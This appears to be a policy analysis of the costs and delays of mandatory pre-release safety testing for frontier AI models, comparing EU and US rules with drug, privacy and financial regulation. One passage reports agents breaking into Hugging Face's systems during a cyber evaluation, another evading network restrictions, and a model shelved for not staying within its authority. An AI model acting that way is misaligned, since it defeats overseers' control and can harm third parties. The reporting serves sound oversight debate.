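Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a capabilities index. By its figures, a model stays at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks, and the best score rises by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the best score rises about 1.1 points in 28 days and 1.8 points in 45.

If every release came 28 days late, the best public models would always be about 1.1 points weaker than without the delay. The gap would not grow from year to year unless the delay also slowed the development of later models. This could happen if a developer needed the revenue from one model to train the next, or if the tests used computers reserved for training. Otherwise the developer's researchers can keep working during the tests. They can usually also start using the new model themselves, since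 the Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the EU market. The risks of internal use must still be acceptable.

A developer's commercial loss depends heavily on what its rivals do. Suppose a model would normally lead the index for 49 days before a rival overtakes it. If only this developer has to wait, a 21-day delay cuts its time in the lead to 28 days, and a 38-day delay cuts it to 11. If the rival has to wait equally long, the developer keeps all 49 days. Even under the same rule, a developer that prepares its tests early will gain time on one that starts only when the final version is ready, because its delay will be shorter.

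While a release is delayed, users lose the difference between the new model and the best one they already have. Suppose the new model would save each user 20 minutes a day more than the existing one. Over a 21-day delay, each user would lose 7 hours, which few would notice, but ten million users would lose 70 million hours. The 20-minute figure is invented and probably too high for a routine upgrade, but the example shows why a delay can cause a large loss even if nobody complains.

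The loss could be more serious for people who defend computer systems. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. While defenders wait for such a model, attackers who find these flaws by other means can keep using them.

But a developer can give defenders early access without releasing the model to everyone. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. ITPro also cites a report that banks and other operators of critical infrastructure might receive models before the public under the planned executive order. A later general release can even help the defenders in such a programme, because it gives them more time to repair their systems before most attackers get the model. Defenders outside the programme,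 such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, must wait for the general release to use the model themselves, though they benefit from any repairs to the software they use.

Somebody also has to choose who gets early access. The executive order gives federal agencies a part in the choice, and Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government could use such powers against companies it is in conflict with. The Code lists access for vetted users among its safety measures, but a commercial programme for European partners might still count as putting the model on the EU market, which would require the full assessment first. A legislator who wants both long tests and early help for defenders should specify in the law whether such a programme counts.

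### Competition with China

A minimum that applies equally to all the developers it covers changes their competitive position only against developers it doesn't cover. In American debates, these are mainly Chinese companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Like Hochul's argument for consistency, her warning is not an objection to a single federal minimum. Someone could still argue that even a uniform American rule would make American developers wait while Chinese developers released their models.

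The law's scope determines which developers have to wait. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a Chinese developer that sells there has the same legal duties as an American one. An American law could likewise cover every model offered in the United States, but it could not delay releases in China or most other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models overall. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so this gap is a rough guide to how far ahead American developers are. A 21-day delay would shorten that lead from about 120 days to 99, and a 38-day delay would shorten it to 82. The full 90-day wait in the draft executive order would shorten it to 30.

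These delays reduce the lead between public releases only once. If development continues at the same pace, delaying a second model does not take another 21 days off the lead. The lead in what each country's developers can build need not shrink at all, because American researchers can work with an unreleased model, and so can government agencies under the executive order. Chinese developers who learn from the public outputs of American models would also have to wait for those outputs.

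The argument is stronger for commercial competition. A customer who chooses a Chinese model while an American one is in testing may not come back, and lost revenue leaves less money for chips and the next training run. A three-week delay would probably make little difference to a company with a four-month lead. A three-month delay could make a big difference, and so could a three-week delay if the lead shrank to one month. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to keep a minimum short and let testing start early, but it does little to justify having no minimum.

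### Interruptions and their causes

The interruption closest in length to a testing minimum happened in June 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to end all public access. According to Anthropic, as reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to two of its models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions.

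The suspension lasted 19 days, almost as long as the 21-day delay in the table. But it came from an emergency order prompted by a reported vulnerability, not from a testing requirement, and it affected people already using the model. They had to change their work without warning, whereas customers waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. A day of suspension therefore probably harms users more than a day of added delay, and the episode would be a poor basis for estimating the burden of a minimum.

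Bullock criticises the government for being caught by surprise and for using powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the company. Defenders of a minimum could argue that better testing before release would make such surprises rarer, but one case cannot establish this, especially since people disagree about how serious the vulnerability was.

OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 were its own decisions, and no law required them. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. In September it stopped more of its work after another agent got around network restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority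 in internal tests. The shelved release counts against the claim that test results seldom change what a developer does, although it is a single decision in a year of unusual public pressure.

Critics of European regulation often point to products that arrived late in the EU. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because the Irish data protection authority had raised questions about privacy. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU until March 2025, after a dispute about training on European users' posts. Apple held back some AI features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. All three cases came before the Code, and none involved tests for dangerous capabilities.

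They do show that companies are willing to release a product elsewhere before they release it in Europe. A minimum that applied only in the EU could have the same effect, and Europeans would then bear most of the delay. This is less likely with the Code than with privacy law, because a developer can use the results of one set of capability tests everywhere. It therefore has little to gain from launching later in Europe, unless it wants to release the model elsewhere before the tests are finished.

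### Evidence from drug review

Medicine has a much longer record of making products wait for tests. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, while the share of ineffective drugs among them seemed hardly to have changed. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equal to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

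Peltzman's estimate depends on how many drugs companies would have introduced without the new law. He projected this from earlier years, but the number might have fallen anyway if easy discoveries were running out. His study still supports the critics' argument that regulators may pay too little attention to the harm from delay, because patients who would have benefited from a missing drug are usually harder to identify than those harmed by a bad one.

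Evidence on the other side comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008). A 1992 law set deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether to approve drugs. The study compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a warning of the most serious kind.

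These figures are uncertain. Withdrawals are rare, and the study's 95% confidence interval for them ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The FDA also disputed the data. Difficult applications may take up all the available time and lead to more problems later, in which case the deadline would not be the cause. The study gives a reason to worry about rushed reviews, but it doesn't reliably measure how much harm they do.

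Neither study transfers easily to AI. The loss in Peltzman's estimate came from drugs that never reached patients, whereas a 28-day minimum postpones a model that already exists. Clinical trials and review take years, and the FDA can reject a drug, but an effort minimum alone gives no one the power to reject a model. Patients also bear most of the risks of the drugs they take, so they and their doctors have good reason to avoid bad ones. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, so Peltzman's confidence that the market punishes bad products is harder to justify in such cases.

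A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it within hours of discovering a problem, while a drug company has to recall pills from pharmacies and homes. This supports the critics' objection to delay, because long tests before release are less valuable for hosted models than for models whose weights the developer publishes and can't take back.

### Less testing for minor updates

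Developers often update a model several times between major releases, and a month of new tests for every small change would be excessive. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law therefore asks for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critical commentary on the proposal.

Small exempt updates can add up to a large untested change. Suppose an update is exempt if it scores less than 2 points above the previous version on Epoch's index. A developer that updates its model every month and keeps pace with the frontier gains about 1.2 points each time. Every update would be exempt, but after six months the model would score about 7 points higher than the version the testers examined. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version solves this problem, because the second update would then require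 a full test.

The European Commission's text relies on judgement instead of a numerical threshold to determine when a model needs a new assessment. One is needed when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the safety case no longer holds, for example because of material changes through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. Even without such grounds, developers must update the report on their most capable models every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

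Lighter testing is not always faster. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that basic access to the model may be enough for outside evaluators when an update is minor, but still recommends at least 20 business days. To get updates to users sooner, the law would also have to shorten that period.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

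The Code's exemption from external evaluation depends on comparing the new model with an earlier one, called the safe reference model, for the risk in question. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

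- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- Its scores on "light-weight benchmarks", for general ability and for the specific risk, are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- There are no known differences between the two models that could materially increase the risk, and no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

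The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It does little to shorten the delay for a new flagship model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. Delays to flagship releases cost developers the most, but those releases are also the most likely to bring a dangerous new ability.

The weakness is that the developer uses light tests to decide whether a model needs more thorough ones. Suppose the old model solves a certain kind of hacking task in 0.5% of attempts and the new one in 2%. On a benchmark with a hundred such tasks and one attempt at each, the old model will solve an average of 0.5 tasks and the new one 2. Random variation can easily hide a difference this small. With a hundred independent attempts at a single task, the old model has a 39% chance of at least one success and the new one 87%.

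The Code partly protects against this. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer must run them under the Code's general rules for evaluations and leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. On a strict reading, the developer would have to give both models many attempts even at the light stage, which would make the comparison more reliable but use up some of the time the exemption was supposed to save.

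A reference model that was on the market before July 2025 may never have undergone the kind of tests the Code now requires. If its developer underestimated its capabilities, a new model with the same scores will be underestimated too. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing work. At the frontier's recent pace, the best score rises by about 7 points in that time.

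### Deadlines for the evaluator

An outside evaluator with too few staff could delay a release indefinitely if it had no deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would prevent this by setting a deadline for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. After the deadline, the developer could release the model even if CAISI was late only because it lacked staff or computers.

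Khan objects that under such a rule, the models CAISI is too busy to examine would reach the public with the least testing. She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it runs out of time. She also expects experts to be scarcer than computing power, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

These rules have different effects when models have to queue for testing. Suppose an evaluator can test two models at once, needs 28 days for each, and receives four on the same day. It finishes the first two on day 28 and the others on day 56. Under a 45-day deadline with automatic release, the last two models could go out after only 17 days of testing. A 14-day extension would give the evaluator until day 59, enough time to finish both. With no deadline and ten models in the queue, the last two developers would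 wait 140 days, which is longer than the four-month lead over open models.

A deadline with one short extension seems the best of these options. It gives developers a latest possible date and lets the evaluator finish in most cases. The period should begin only when the evaluator has working access to the model and the information it needs, so that a developer can't shorten the test by handing things over slowly. The drug study, though uncertain, suggests that an evaluator under time pressure may finish on schedule by doing worse work. A report that lists the tests the evaluator had no time to run would at least make this visible.

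## What does compliance cost, and does it favour large developers?

A month of thorough testing probably costs a developer a few million dollars per major release, mostly for long test runs and staff. This cost would be negligible for the largest developers, but a small company might struggle to pay it. The American laws and bills exempt most small companies from their heavier duties, so the objection that a minimum favours large developers is weaker in the United States than in the EU, where the AI Act's compute threshold is much lower.

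### Computing power

A single attempt at a test is cheap. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models worked on hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests with a limit of 1,000 steps, paid under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most harder ones and nearly $100 for a few.

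Repeated attempts make testing expensive. At $10 an attempt, a hundred attempts at each of a hundred tasks cost $100,000. Ten attempts at each would cost only $10,000, but a model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would usually fail all ten.

Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. UK AISI found that success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time it doubled the budget. In its example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. Adding 5.4 points to the 5% rate takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while adding 5.4 points to the 30% rate would take another 50 million.

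A rule that demanded the highest achievable score would have no obvious stopping point. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly into attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers could reasonably stop near the lowest point, unless they expect attackers who can afford to continue. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $500, which would not deter a criminal group.

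Longer tasks need far more computing power. An agent (a model that works through a task on its own) needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. UK AISI found this relationship in 211 software tasks by METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks.

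Bowley writes in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester*, a blog post that cites an AISI paper, that the best 100-million-token run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took about ten hours. At that rate, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost $800 and take about 100 hours. A hundred such attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks would cost $1.6 million, and testers would have to run many of them at once to finish within a month.

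But testers can sometimes find a serious capability for little money. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens each, and the model completed the whole attack three times. Bowley says Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which would put the ten attempts at about $4,000.

These are roughly the prices that outside customers pay. It costs a developer less to run its own model, unless the developer is short of chips and has to turn customers away to make room for the tests.

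### Staff, experts and external evaluators

If 20 people work on the tests for the Code's example of 20 business days, and each costs the developer $2,000 a day, the total is $800,000. That rate, equivalent to $500,000 for a year of 250 working days, is a guess, and some specialists at frontier developers earn far more.

Developers may also need outside experts, such as virologists who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. New tests often also need people to attempt the tasks, so that testers can compare the model with a human. METR collected 563 such attempts, totalling more than 1,500 hours, for HCAST, a set of 189 tasks published in 2025. At an assumed $150 an hour, 1,500 hours would cost $225,000. A developer can reuse the tests until its models solve nearly all of them. The Code's recitals also encourage developers to share methods and infrastructure.

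Evaluators seldom publish their fees, so the cost of external evaluation is hard to estimate. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. UK AISI tests models at public expense. A law that required external evaluation of every major release probably could not rely on charities and foreign governments to fund it. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint leaves open who would pay. The FRONTIER Act would let developers pay their auditors, as long as neither had a financial interest in the other.

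The budget below covers one major release. The test run prices come from the figures above, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 100 tasks × 100 attempts × $10 | $100,000 |
| Week-long tasks | 20 tasks × 100 attempts × $800 | $1,600,000 |
| The developer's own testers | 20 people × 20 days × $2,000 | $800,000 |
| Outside experts | 10 people × 80 hours × $300 | $240,000 |
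| External evaluators | 10 people × 20 days × $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $3,140,000 |

The week-long tasks account for half of the total cost, and their cost is also the least certain. With ten attempts at each of these tasks instead of a hundred, the total would fall to $1.7 million. If each attempt needed ten billion tokens instead of one billion, these tasks alone would cost $16 million. The budget also excludes fine-tuning, because developers do not normally publish what it costs.

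### Paperwork

The most detailed estimate of the RAISE Act's compliance cost comes from a critic. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000.

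Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law's costs are, but the range may be wide only because language models are poor at this kind of estimate. He also used the June 2025 text, which later amendments changed a great deal.

An earlier test of his method used a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed for AI developers. The official estimate of compliance time was 333 hours. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an article published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours from three language models. It concludes that official figures are systematically too low, but for this rule one model's estimate was below the official figure and another was only 14% above it.

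Even Rinehart's highest estimate probably leaves out most of the testing. Twenty people working eight hours a day for 20 days put in 3,200 hours, more than his maximum for everything in the first year. His figures are more useful as an estimate of the paperwork.

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so it does not estimate the cost of complying with the Code. The sponsors of the American laws and bills describe the burden as small but give no figure.

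New York will also charge developers fees to fund the office that enforces the RAISE Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If the office sets the fees in proportion to revenue, they will burden all the companies that pay them equally, whereas a flat fee would burden the smallest of those companies most.

Adding the highest paperwork estimate and a new set of tests to the budget brings the cost of a year with one major release to about $3.8 million. A developer with three major releases would pay about $10 million.

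### Why the same bill weighs more on a small company

Suppose that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever it earns.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $47 billion | about 0.02% |

As a share of revenue, the rule would cost the smallest of these companies more than 900 times as much as the largest. The smallest would give up a fifth of its revenue, leaving much less for research, while the largest could cover the cost with about two hours' sales.

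The cost is only partly fixed. In the example, a small developer with one major release a year and $50 million in revenue would pay $3.8 million, or 7.6% of its revenue. A more capable model costs more to test, because it can attempt longer tasks and people could misuse it in more ways. Large developers usually have more models and more capable ones, so their bills will be higher, but not hundreds of times higher. The burden relative to revenue therefore still falls steeply with size.

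The cost of a testing rule also depends on how much a developer already spends on testing. A $10 million annual minimum would add $1 million to the costs of a large company that already spends $9 million a year, but $9 million to those of a newcomer that spends $1 million. If a bill's sponsors are right that responsible developers already do most of the required work, the bill would add little to established companies' costs and more to those of newcomers that don't yet do that work.

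This is a good argument against applying the same minimum to every AI company. How well it applies to a particular law depends on which companies the law covers.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes additional duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The amended RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws give smaller frontier developers some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and the RAISE Act exempts universities that do academic research.

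The FRONTIER Act sets two tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months instead of a single year. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The Act counts affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

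| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | Relief for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and the Code | Over 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | No threshold | Simplified compliance, including possible exemptions from some reporting |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the additional duties | No published framework or summary of risk assessments |
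| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the additional duties | The same, and no disclosure statements or supervision fee |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | No framework or annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | No licensed outside verifier |

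Legislators could attach an effort minimum to any of the American tiers. With the $500 million revenue threshold, a minimum that cost $10 million a year would take at most 2% of a developer's revenue. A developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's upper tier would have average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year and pay about 0.6% of it.

The lower tier's minimum of $10 million a year is a much larger share of revenue than of AI spending. For a company with revenue of $50 million over three years, it would equal 60% of average annual revenue. But such a company would also have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, mostly money from investors or a parent company, and the minimum would add at most 3% to that. A company that can raise a billion dollars for AI can probably raise another $30 million to test it over three years.

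The sponsors expect few companies to meet even the lower thresholds. New York Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, estimated that the original bill covered fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The RAISE Act*. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says the FRONTIER Act is aimed at only a "handful" of companies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

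In Europe, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow its rules. In a statement included in the European Commission's text, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They ask the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest it quickly, consider capability as well as compute, and concentrate enforcement on risks specific to the most advanced models.

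A rough calculation shows why they are worried. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, while a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. The $3.8 million for a year with one release would add 27% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 3% to the cost of the larger one. As chips improve, more small companies will be able to afford the smaller run.

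The Code's recitals say that simplified ways of complying should be possible for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, the next category up. Under the EU's definitions, the first group have fewer than 250 employees and the second fewer than 750, with further limits on their finances. But the only example in the recital is an exemption from some reporting, which is a small part of the cost of compliance. The text does not say that a small company may do less elicitation.

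Size-based relief also reduces safety. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and a developer that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would fall outside both of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it would be easy to give more companies relief later but hard to include a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

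### Which smaller companies could still lose

Most of the published objections concern the RAISE Act's original text. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, a campaign page against the bill, argued that the bill would eventually cover every startup because its $100 million threshold applied to training costs over a company's whole lifetime. It also objected that the bill covered models costing only $5 million if they were distilled from, or trained to imitate, a larger model.

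Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), replied that the law would require nothing of the 9,000 New York startups for which one opponent claimed to speak. An AI model he consulted guessed that by 2029 the law might cover about six American developers of frontier models and six companies that distil those models. Neither side had a reliable forecast, but the amendments settled much of the dispute by basing coverage on annual revenue instead of lifetime training costs. The objection about startups now applies mainly to companies that grow past the revenue threshold.

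Crossing a revenue threshold can be expensive. If a $10 million minimum applied only above $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on $10 million in costs for $2 million in additional sales. At a 20% profit margin, it would need $50 million in additional revenue to cover that cost. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for startups that enter the frontier tier.

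A compliance cost of 2% of revenue would be a brief problem for a company that triples its revenue every year, because the share would fall to 0.7% within a year. It would be more serious for a company that grows slowly or depends on investors who do not want to pay for tests. The FRONTIER Act would give a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish a framework and arrange an audit. That is little time to recruit a team of specialists, so an effort minimum would need a longer transition.

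The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers and researchers, told New York's legislators that its members cannot foresee or control what others do with a model after its release, and called the bill a de facto ban on large open models. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argues in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze* that the burden is especially damaging for open-source developers, who have little contact with users.

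Both objected mainly to responsibility for misuse, which an effort minimum does not impose. Developers of open models would still have reason to complain about the cost. They give away a product that competitors sell, so they have less revenue to pay for tests, and they need more thorough tests because anyone can fine-tune the published model. But they cannot withdraw a dangerous model after release, so exempting them would remove the minimum where tests are most useful. Publicly funding tests of open models would be better than an exemption.

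Companies that build on other developers' models would bear the cost mostly through higher prices. If a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the whole $10 million, its prices would rise by 2%, and at the largest developers the increase would be too small to notice. The AI Alliance is more worried that startups will lose free models if open developers stop releasing them. Losing them could cost a startup far more than a price rise, but open-ended liability is more likely to cause that loss than a few million dollars in testing costs.

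Some of these companies might be covered themselves. The American definitions count the compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a startup that slightly modifies an open model trained with 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model. The revenue thresholds would exempt it from the heavier duties, but a minimum without such thresholds should exclude minor modifications. The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act exclude them by generally treating a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

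The shortage of external evaluators is the critics' best argument, because it could hurt even a company with enough money to comply. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from industry associations and think tanks, describes required testing and yearly audits as barriers that disproportionately affect upstart developers. The version of the RAISE Act that passed did not include the audits, but the FRONTIER Act and the Code would both create demand for outside specialists. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse, makes the same argument about the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

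Suppose qualified evaluators can test 12 major models a year, and five large developers reserve two tests each. Only two tests remain for everyone else. Large developers can also sign long contracts and pay more, while a startup may not know its release date six months in advance. The number of evaluators should grow if developers pay well, but training specialists takes years.

The Code makes an exception for developers that look for an evaluator and find none, so the shortage should not stop a small company from releasing its model. But the public then gets a model that no outsider has tested. The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to hire a licensed verifier, and amuse reports that it would also require the government to review each year whether there are enough verifiers. Evaluators could reserve places for new developers, or the government could do the testing itself,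 which Khan thinks might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers.

### The sponsors' replies

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the bill's sponsor, compares it with New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and its 2019 data security law. He points out that Wall Street stayed in New York and says the rules formalised what responsible companies were already doing. This is a fair answer to the prediction that companies will leave the state, but it does not show whether small financial companies paid more than large ones relative to their size, or how many the rules kept from starting.

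In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), the RAISE Act's two sponsors argue that such rules are workable because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the Code. This does show that the rules are workable for large companies, and the Code calls for more testing than the RAISE Act. The French developer Mistral AI also signed, which is better evidence for smaller companies. But in July 2025 Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

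### Do large developers support these bills out of self-interest?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed federal rules, and amuse cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions. Critics suspect that large developers want rules that only they can afford. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs", and the arithmetic above shows how it could work.

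If this were the main motive, we would expect large developers to favour expensive tests and low thresholds, but their record does not fit this well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills. In its own blueprint, OpenAI asks for a fairly mild form of outside evaluation and says that rules should not create unnecessary barriers for startups, though Khan notes that the blueprint never turns this principle into a threshold.

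A developer's interest in avoiding stricter or conflicting state laws better explains why it might accept moderate federal rules. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would both override at least some state laws. The developer may also want to shape the tests. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will usually be a large developer.

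Opponents of the bill also have interests at stake. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) reports that venture capital firms and AI companies had funded Leading the Future, a $100 million political group that chose Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target. In the same interview, Bores says that some venture capital firms and New York startups supported his bill. The R Street letter claims to defend upstarts, but one of its signatories, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. Large technology companies therefore backed both sides of the debate.

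Safety advocates have nothing to gain from weaker competition, yet they support some of the same measures as large developers. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that both groups supported disclosure and third-party audits. A company's support for a bill is a good reason to check the bill's thresholds, the qualifications it requires of evaluators and who writes the standards. The company's motives do not make the bill worse if those provisions are fair to newcomers.

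### Evidence from privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the usual example of a rule that strengthened large technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date.

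Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the relative concentration of the market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, though the effect lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

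The study supports the critics, but because of shared legal risk rather than fixed costs. Websites were also exposed if a vendor broke the rules, so they had reason to keep the vendors they trusted most. Similarly, if banks or hospitals bought only AI models with a long test report, a small developer that the law exempted from testing might still lose customers, unless it could get its model tested voluntarily.

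Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The GDPR applies to companies of every size, and many of those apps came from tiny firms or individuals. The finding is therefore a reason to include size thresholds in a required minimum, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a rule for companies with $500 million in revenue.

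### Evidence from financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison, because it requires companies to pay for outside checks. Under section 404, the managers of a listed company must assess its internal financial controls, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) that companies with a market value of up to $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for those worth more than $1 billion.

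So the smallest companies paid almost nine times as much relative to revenue. These figures are total audit fees, and small companies probably paid relatively more even before the law, but the pattern fits the fixed-cost argument.

Iliev, in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), came closer to isolating the law's effect. Companies had to comply early if outside investors held more than $75 million of their shares, so he compared companies just above this threshold with companies just below it, which should have been similar in other ways. The companies that had to comply paid higher audit fees and reported their earnings more cautiously, and he estimated that, on balance, the law reduced the market value of small companies.

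Costs came down once regulators allowed more flexible audits in 2007. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average annual cost of complying with section 404 fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion, but their managers still have to make an assessment. Legislators could do the same with an effort minimum by requiring small developers to run their own tests but not to hire external evaluators.

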